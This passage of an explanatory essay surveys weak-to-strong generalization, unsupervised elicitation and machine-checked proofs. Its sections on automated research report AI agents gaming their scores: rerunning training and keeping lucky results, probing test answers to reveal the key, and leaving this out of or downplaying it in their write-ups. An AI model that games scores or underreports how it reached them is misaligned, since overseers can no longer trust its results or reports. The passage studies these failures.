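The third result is the most worrying for RLHF, because reward models are meant to predict people's preferences. First training the student on the replies, without the preferences, raised its PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

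In chess, the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped because students learned well from teachers near their own size. The same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences.

The confidence loss changes what the student trains to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a definite label is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives to that label. The confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current answer rounded to yes or no:

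loss = (1 − α) × CE(teacher's label) + α × CE(student's own answer).

Suppose the teacher's label is "no" but the student gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent. If α, the weight on the student's own answer, is 0, training pushes that probability towards zero. If α is 0.75, the loss is lowest when the student gives "yes" a probability of 75 percent, so the student keeps its answer. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, giving weight to the student's own answers raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

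The method makes sense only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its teacher. That may be why it slightly reduced the performance of smaller students, whose own answers were less reliable.

### Why the right answer can be easier to learn

Suppose a fluent Italian speaker receives 1,000 translations that a beginner has marked right or wrong. She will soon work out that the marks are about accuracy, even if the beginner made many mistakes. If those mistakes follow no pattern she can see, she can reproduce them only by memorising them. But if the beginner marks every idiom wrong, the fluent speaker may learn the rule "accurate and contains no idioms".

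Burns and colleagues expect that a strong model that can write complicated programs should already represent whether a program does what the user asked. The weaker teacher's labels then only have to show the model which of the many things it can recognise people want it to report, rather than teach it the task.

The researchers found some evidence for this in the student's internal activity. A simple linear classifier fitted to that activity, using correct labels, averaged 72 percent accuracy on a selection of the language tasks. When they first trained the student on the teacher's partly wrong labels, a classifier fitted the same way reached 78 percent. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82 percent. Training on the teacher's labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the student's activity.

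Students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

Students copied more of the teacher's mistakes when they trained for longer. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR on language tasks and 5 points on predicting preferences, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, ordinary training should lead to perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero. A strong student's advantage therefore depends partly on not fully learning to reproduce the teacher's labels.

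A weak teacher can also pass on things the student doesn't know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, comparing each student with a copy trained on correct labels.

| Who got the question right | How often the weakly taught student was right |
|---|---|
| The copy trained on correct labels, but not the teacher | 71.9% |
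| The teacher, but not the copy trained on correct labels | 42.2% |

The first figure reflects knowledge the student already had. The paper attributes the second to knowledge from the teacher, but chance differences between training runs may explain part of it.

Students improved more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed from their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy. The same paper compared 130 language models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that continues, models may have less to learn from one another.

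### How disagreement with the teacher limits error

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

For each question x, let T(x) be the correct answer, W(x) the teacher's label and S(x) the student's answer after training. All of these are numbers, such as estimates of rent. The distance between two sets of answers is their average squared difference:

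d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²].

The theorem states that

d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W).

On the left is the student's error. On the right is the teacher's error minus the disagreement that remains after training. For the result to hold:

- The student must be able to represent the correct answers, so T must be in the set V of functions that it can learn.
- V must be convex, meaning that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This is true when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.
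- Training must find the function in V that is closest to the teacher's labels over all possible questions.

The proof starts by expanding the teacher's error:

d(W, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, W) + 2E[(T − S)(S − W)].

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. Because V is convex and contains both S and T, it also contains every function S + t(T − S) for t between 0 and 1. None of these can be closer to W than S is, since S is the closest function in V. Therefore

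t²d(S, T) + 2tE[(T − S)(S − W)] ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink towards zero shows that the last term cannot be negative.

Suppose flats with one, two and three rooms rent for 500, 600 and 700. The student can only learn straight lines, so it fits the line closest to the teacher's three estimates.

| Teacher's errors | Teacher's squared error | Disagreement after training | Student's squared error |
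|---|---|---|---|
| +20, −40, +20 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| +30, −30, +30 | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| +20, +20, +20 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

In the first row, the teacher estimates rents of 520, 560 and 720. The straight line closest to those estimates gives 500, 600 and 700, which are the true rents. In the third row, the teacher overestimates every rent by 20, and the student learns this error because a straight line fits the estimates perfectly. The second row combines both kinds of error, and the student removes only the part that doesn't fit a line.

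A more flexible student could do worse. If it could also learn curves, it could match all three estimates in the first row and be no better than the teacher. A good student for this purpose can easily represent the truth but has difficulty representing the teacher's mistakes.

Real training meets the conditions only approximately. Charikar and colleagues show that a similar result holds even if the student can only come close to the correct answers and sees a limited number of examples. The guarantee then includes extra error terms, which shrink as the student's best possible answers get closer to the correct ones and the number of examples grows.

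*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theorem to classification, where the model chooses between categories, as in Burns and colleagues' experiment. The paper measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add an upper limit. With d now standing for that divergence, they show that

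d(T, W) − d(T, S) ≤ C√d(W, S),

where C is a positive constant. The left side is the student's improvement. Training on weak labels minimises d(W, S), so the more completely it succeeds, the less the student can improve on its teacher. Their theorem also allows the student to become worse than the teacher by up to the same amount, because a student can disagree with correct labels as well as wrong ones.

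Yao and colleagues prove a similar limit for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident too. They therefore recommend choosing a well-calibrated teacher and not training the student for too long.

### What if the mistakes are easy to copy?

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of errors the teacher made, but not the number. In one test, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers perfectly. The student then did little better than the teacher. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the teacher's error rate, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

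They also took a teacher that the student could copy and added random errors to its labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before they added the errors. As with the second set of rents, the student copied only the errors it could predict.

In the most extreme test, every question included the teacher's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match its label just by repeating that verdict. The average PGR fell from about 20 percent on the original tasks to 0.2 percent, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent.

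This approach requires people's errors to be harder for the student to learn than the right answers, but it does not require people to be right on hard cases. Random errors meet this condition, and so do systematic errors whose pattern is hard for the student to represent. Large language models did not copy many of the systematic errors that small ones make. Averaging the small model's repeated answers to a question would not have removed those errors.

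Burns and colleagues have two main reservations about applying their results to people. The first is that human errors may be easy for a strong model to predict. GPT-4 first learned to continue human text, not to imitate the labels of small models. A strong model may have an excellent representation of what people would say, including their mistakes. If people label "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" as true, the model could fit that label by predicting what most people believe. The same strategy would fit the labels on easy questions just as well, since people usually get those right.

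The second is that the pretraining data probably contained human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, which may have made the right answers unusually easy for the student to produce. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge might be about things no person has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out.

A test with images partly addresses the second reservation. AlexNet, an older network, labelled photographs for two newer models that had learned from images without category labels.

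| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student taught by AlexNet | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The students could therefore learn from weak labels without having seen answers of this kind before. But AlexNet's errors are not human errors, so the test doesn't address the first reservation. Experiments with human teachers remain rare, though Burns and colleagues suggest having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models, which would test both human errors and a large gap in ability.

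### Teaching only the easy cases

People could also avoid predictable mistakes by labelling only cases they are sure about. This would require them to recognise those cases and the model to apply what it learned from them to harder ones.

Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. They trained models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below various limits between 800 and 1300. The models improved on average, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

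On the language tasks, the researchers rated a question's difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer it reliably. Large models often did well after training only on easy questions, though adding harder ones generally improved their performance. When GPT-4 rated the difficulty instead, training on the easy questions worked very well, but the researchers caution that these ratings may have been unreliable, because some questions GPT-4 rated as hard were merely long.

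Every label in these tests was correct, so this is a different problem from learning from wrong labels. The difficulty is that rules that give the same answers on easy cases can give different answers on hard ones. A chess beginner might learn from easy puzzles that capturing the queen is always good, and only a harder puzzle would show otherwise.

### Letting the model supply its own labels

If a strong model already represents the task, people might not need to label any examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own labels and then trained the models on those labels.

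Their method looks for labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels D by

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. P(D) is the sum of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples), where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ.

For instance, suppose the model must judge whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether correct code is more harmless than code that cheats its tests. Labelling both statements true follows one recognisable idea of harmlessness, so each label makes the other easier to predict. The model can't also label the reverse of either statement true. Without this rule against contradictions, it could raise its score by giving every example the same label.

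The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It adds or changes one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. Even if all the initial labels are wrong, the final accuracy falls only moderately.

| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
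| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

The third row compares the method directly with human labels. Each human training label came from one person, but the answer key was a majority vote of four. Training on the model's own labels therefore improved agreement with a group's opinion, which is not quite the same as exceeding what people know.

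Language models are far better than people at the fourth task. Five people labelled pairs of posts and were right 60 percent of the time on the test examples. When the researchers used 48 human-labelled pairs to show the model what to do, it did not reach its full ability. Only 53.8 percent of those labels were right, which is close to chance. Labels that poor contain almost no information about the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can avoid copying ordinary human mistakes.

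The researchers then used their method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with one trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. Another Anthropic reward model rated the two about equally overall. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

People still have to tell the model what to judge and check that it has understood. In one test, researchers always counted the poem containing the word "sun" as the better of two, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than chance. A model cannot discover a personal preference by making its own labels more consistent.

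### When something else is easier to notice than the truth

A model's labels can also consistently track something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy cases on tasks where truth was not the most noticeable difference between examples.

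In one test, models had to classify political statements as true or false. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In another test, a character in the question agreed at random with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, which lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution, which is presumably less noticeable to the model, usually changed accuracy by less than two points.

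The result about agreement is relevant to Burns and colleagues' first reservation, because a model that represents human beliefs more prominently than the truth might learn those beliefs even without human labels. The researchers could detect the mistake here because they had the correct answers, but nobody would be able to detect it on a question beyond human ability.

Training on easy cases had an advantage when one kind of example was rare. Canavan and colleagues asked models to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99 percent of the unlabelled training examples were safe. They measured the chance that a method would rank a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50 percent. No method that learned from these examples exceeded 75 percent. A classifier trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached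 87 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one.

All the methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics, even though the value judgements had no correct answer. Combining several methods only partly helped. The study did not include weak-to-strong training, and some of its datasets were artificial, such as one that mixed school mathematics with political opinions. But it shows that good results on standard tests are poor evidence that a method will find the truth when other patterns are more obvious.

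### Improving the teacher or choosing its best labels

A strong model could help its teacher before the teacher labels anything. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers. Four 7-billion-parameter models learned to answer questions using these debates, and their averaged answers became the labels for the larger model.

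| Task | Teacher without debate | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, labels from debate | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% → 76% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% → 69% |
| Common-sense reading questions | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% → 57% |
| Human preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% → 70% |

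The PGR makes these improvements look larger than they are. The teacher and ceiling were at most four percentage points apart, so a gain of about one point in accuracy could close much of the gap. On human preferences, even the ceiling was only slightly better than guessing, so doubling the PGR there means very little.

The confidence loss, which had worked well for Burns and colleagues, raised the PGR on one of these tasks and lowered it on two. Teacher and student were much closer in size here than in the earlier experiment's most successful pairings, so there may have been less reason to favor the student's confident predictions over the teacher's labels.

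Another option is to train the student on only some of the teacher's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct, then trained the student only on the answers the network scored as most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, 98 percent of the selected labels were correct. The students did about as well as students trained on correct labels in five of eight pairings, better in one and worse in two.

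The method also worked in mathematics with a very weak teacher. The teacher solved about 4 percent of a set of competition problems, and the student's score on them rose from 18.9 to 26.6 percent. Correct labels would have raised it to 27.4 percent. But randomly selected weak labels raised it to 26.0 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing the best ones.

Training the network that selects labels requires correct answers to related questions. In the mathematics test, these came from an easier set of problems. The method stopped working well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method therefore depends on people being right about similar questions, but not about the ones the student needs to learn.

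Other methods use the student's own knowledge to decide when to follow a teacher. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to recognise questions the student could answer, and used the student's own answers for those. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gave the student several teachers and let it learn how much weight to give each. Training began with examples on which the teachers agreed, and the student usually came to give the best teacher the most weight. If the teachers shared a misconception, though, starting with those examples would reinforce it.

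### AI agents search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to automate this research. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their task was to train a 4-billion-parameter student using labels from a half-billion-parameter teacher.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods to predict which chat reply people preferred. Their best PGR was 23 percent. The agents reached 97 percent within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

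One of the agents' methods estimated how often the teacher erred on different kinds of examples, then combined the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, giving the teacher less weight where it seemed unreliable. This method reached a PGR of 78 percent. Another reached 75 percent by keeping labels that the student could predict from its own representation of the examples and that matched the labels of similar examples. The second method removes scattered errors, but it could preserve human errors that follow a familiar pattern, since those would also be easy to predict.

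The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks it had not been developed for, but another of the agents' methods failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to make the model express its own preferences.

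The 97 percent figure may be too high, because the agents could check their score as often as they liked. Some repeated the training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need to learn from the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block them.

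Even honest searching relied on the score, which the researchers could calculate only because they had the correct answers. For questions that people cannot answer, agents would have to develop their methods on ones that people can answer. This approach would depend on the errors in people's labels following similar patterns in both cases.

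## What must people still get right when a machine can check the answer?

Some tasks can be checked without a set of correct answers, which the agents' search for weak-to-strong methods needed. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a proof checker can test each line of a proof. For these tasks, people must define success correctly before the AI begins its search, but they don't have to do the task, rank attempts or judge arguments.

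Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is correct, and a program that checks perfectly will find it. But if the program also accepts 1 percent of wrong solutions, about 50 wrong ones will pass along with about five correct ones. On an easier problem, where half the attempts are right, 99 percent of the solutions the same program accepts would be correct. So a check that works well on easy tasks can fail badly on the hard ones, where an AI might exceed people.

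### Go with and without human games

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict people's moves from about 30 million positions in online games and then improved by playing against itself.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). It knew the rules and began by playing at random, then improved by repeating these steps:

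1. A network looks at the position and gives each move a probability p. It also predicts the result of the game as a number v between −1 and 1.
2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which leads to better move probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses a move using π and plays on until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

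The second part of the formula trains the network to choose, without searching, the moves it previously found only by searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. Amplification works similarly, with a person splitting questions instead of a search exploring moves. The difference is that z comes from the rules, so a shared misconception about good play can't persist if it loses games.

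After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained a similar network on expert human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. This supports Christiano's argument that modeling people more accurately is not a way to surpass them.

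People still had to supply exact rules. Human Go players usually agree on when a game is over and which stones are dead. A program that plays at random can't do this, so the researchers used a version of the scoring rules that gives a definite result for every possible final position.

### Practising on problems with checkable answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar approach for language models in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its model R1-Zero practised on mathematics and programming problems without demonstrations of how to reason. A program compared the model's final answers with an answer key or ran its code against tests. R1-Zero's score on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for this because it had found that such models can be exploited during large-scale training.

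For each problem, the model makes several attempts and learns from how each one compares with the others. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / standard deviation(r).

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from them. The model must therefore already succeed occasionally, and in R1-Zero this initial ability came from training on human text. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so the comparison between the two is only partial.

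A single reward also gives little information about what went wrong in a long attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes using the explanations that many checkers already produce, such as the error message from a program that crashes. The model rereads its attempt with the message in view, then trains to make the same predictions without the message. This method needs no stronger teacher and no reward model.

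Automatic checks can also let an AI surpass human experts in fields other than mathematics. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that optimised low-level code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The result outperformed the best human versions by more than 15 percent. The engineers who had set the task said the system's strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better".

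### The proofs of 2026

The strictest checks are in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places certain zeros of a function on a single line and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release was code without an accompanying paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification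 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof runs to about 17 million lines, and nobody had to read them all to know it was right. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker also accepted the proof. Understanding it is taking longer, and although Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, it still reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements that it didn't prove.

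This is the clearest case of an AI helping to do what no person had managed. Maier reports that Alpöge, in the four-page note announcing the proof, described discovering it while working with Claude. The certificate establishes that the theorem is true, but not how much of the idea came from each of them or which part of Claude's training made the proof possible.

It is also hard to say how much people contributed to another major result, though this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results fully in Lean. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his dealings with OpenAI and the progress he had made with Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces that progress to a programme begun by Diego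 Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Sometimes the human contribution is clearer because people have already found the argument. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working largely on its own, translated a proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days. A community of mathematicians had been working on the same translation since 2024, and Claude exceeded them in speed and persistence.

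### What the program cannot decide

A checker can confirm only that an answer meets the conditions it was given. The table shows what this leaves to people.

| Task | What the program checks | What people must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Who won | The rules, including how to score any final position |
| A problem with a known answer | Whether the final answer matches | The answer key |
| A formal proof | Whether every step follows | The statement, the definitions behind it and the checker |
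| A computer program | Whether it passes the tests | Tests that a wrong program would fail |
| A new training method | Whether the trained model's score rises | A score that luck cannot raise |

Even a two-line statement of a theorem can contain a mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are whole numbers above zero and n is a whole number of at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a statement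 that has nothing to do with Fermat's.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Other statements involve concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Stating the Hodge conjecture, for example, takes over 10,000 additional lines of code. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions its statement needs fill about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, presumably because most mistakes in them would make the theorem false.

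Readers can also assume that a program checked more than it did. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, which a checker would have caught.

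The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug, since fixed by Lean's developers, that let Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports a short spike of such discoveries in 2026, as AI models became good at finding bugs, but Breitner had not seen an AI exploit one without being asked to. In response, Breitner built a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. The Lean communities ran it and several other checkers on the Riemann proof, so a bug in one checker could not by itself have let a bad proof pass.

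Fixing a bug or restating a theorem takes expertise, but people have to do it only once for each checker or theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the role of AI, which they call "remarkably good at proving theorems", but they warn that a rushed attempt to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

### When a score rewards luck

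Tests of practical work are usually easier to satisfy by accident or by cheating. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a case from the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Their work was to be compared with the method that learns from error messages, which people had published too recently for either model to have seen. Neither model had internet access.

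When the models struggled to improve the score, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had done the same thing.

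Once the researchers excluded these gains, Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, or 15 percent after allowing for its slower training. It seemed to rely on methods Sol had already learned. The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but neither model fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it.

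The task had an automatic score, so the lack of a check can't fully explain these failures. But each test of an idea took hours of computing, whereas AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. The score also couldn't show whether a method was new or why it worked, so people had to read the models' work to find out.

### Research without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU time to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

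The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

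Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach to the question. However, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewing assistants never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use them to train better researchers, much as they use proof checkers. Their experiment can't show whether the reviewers had this ability, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

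Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested such judgement directly in *TASTE*. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Models then had to identify which of two proposals a researcher had preferred.

| Judgements compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
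| All preferences before discussion | 53% |
| Preferences after discussion, held with strong confidence | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the final pairs. Almost all the other models' scores were indistinguishable from chance, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Some errors had little to do with research judgement. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, and that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt.

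The researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion, so a single expert's preference would be a poor training signal. Discussion and stricter selection made the labels more consistent, but the labels are still human opinions. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read literature published up to 2025 and write over 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers from 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals scored lower, and the largest gap was in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper scored worst. The experts were predicting success, so a good idea whose merit they couldn't recognise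 would also have scored badly.
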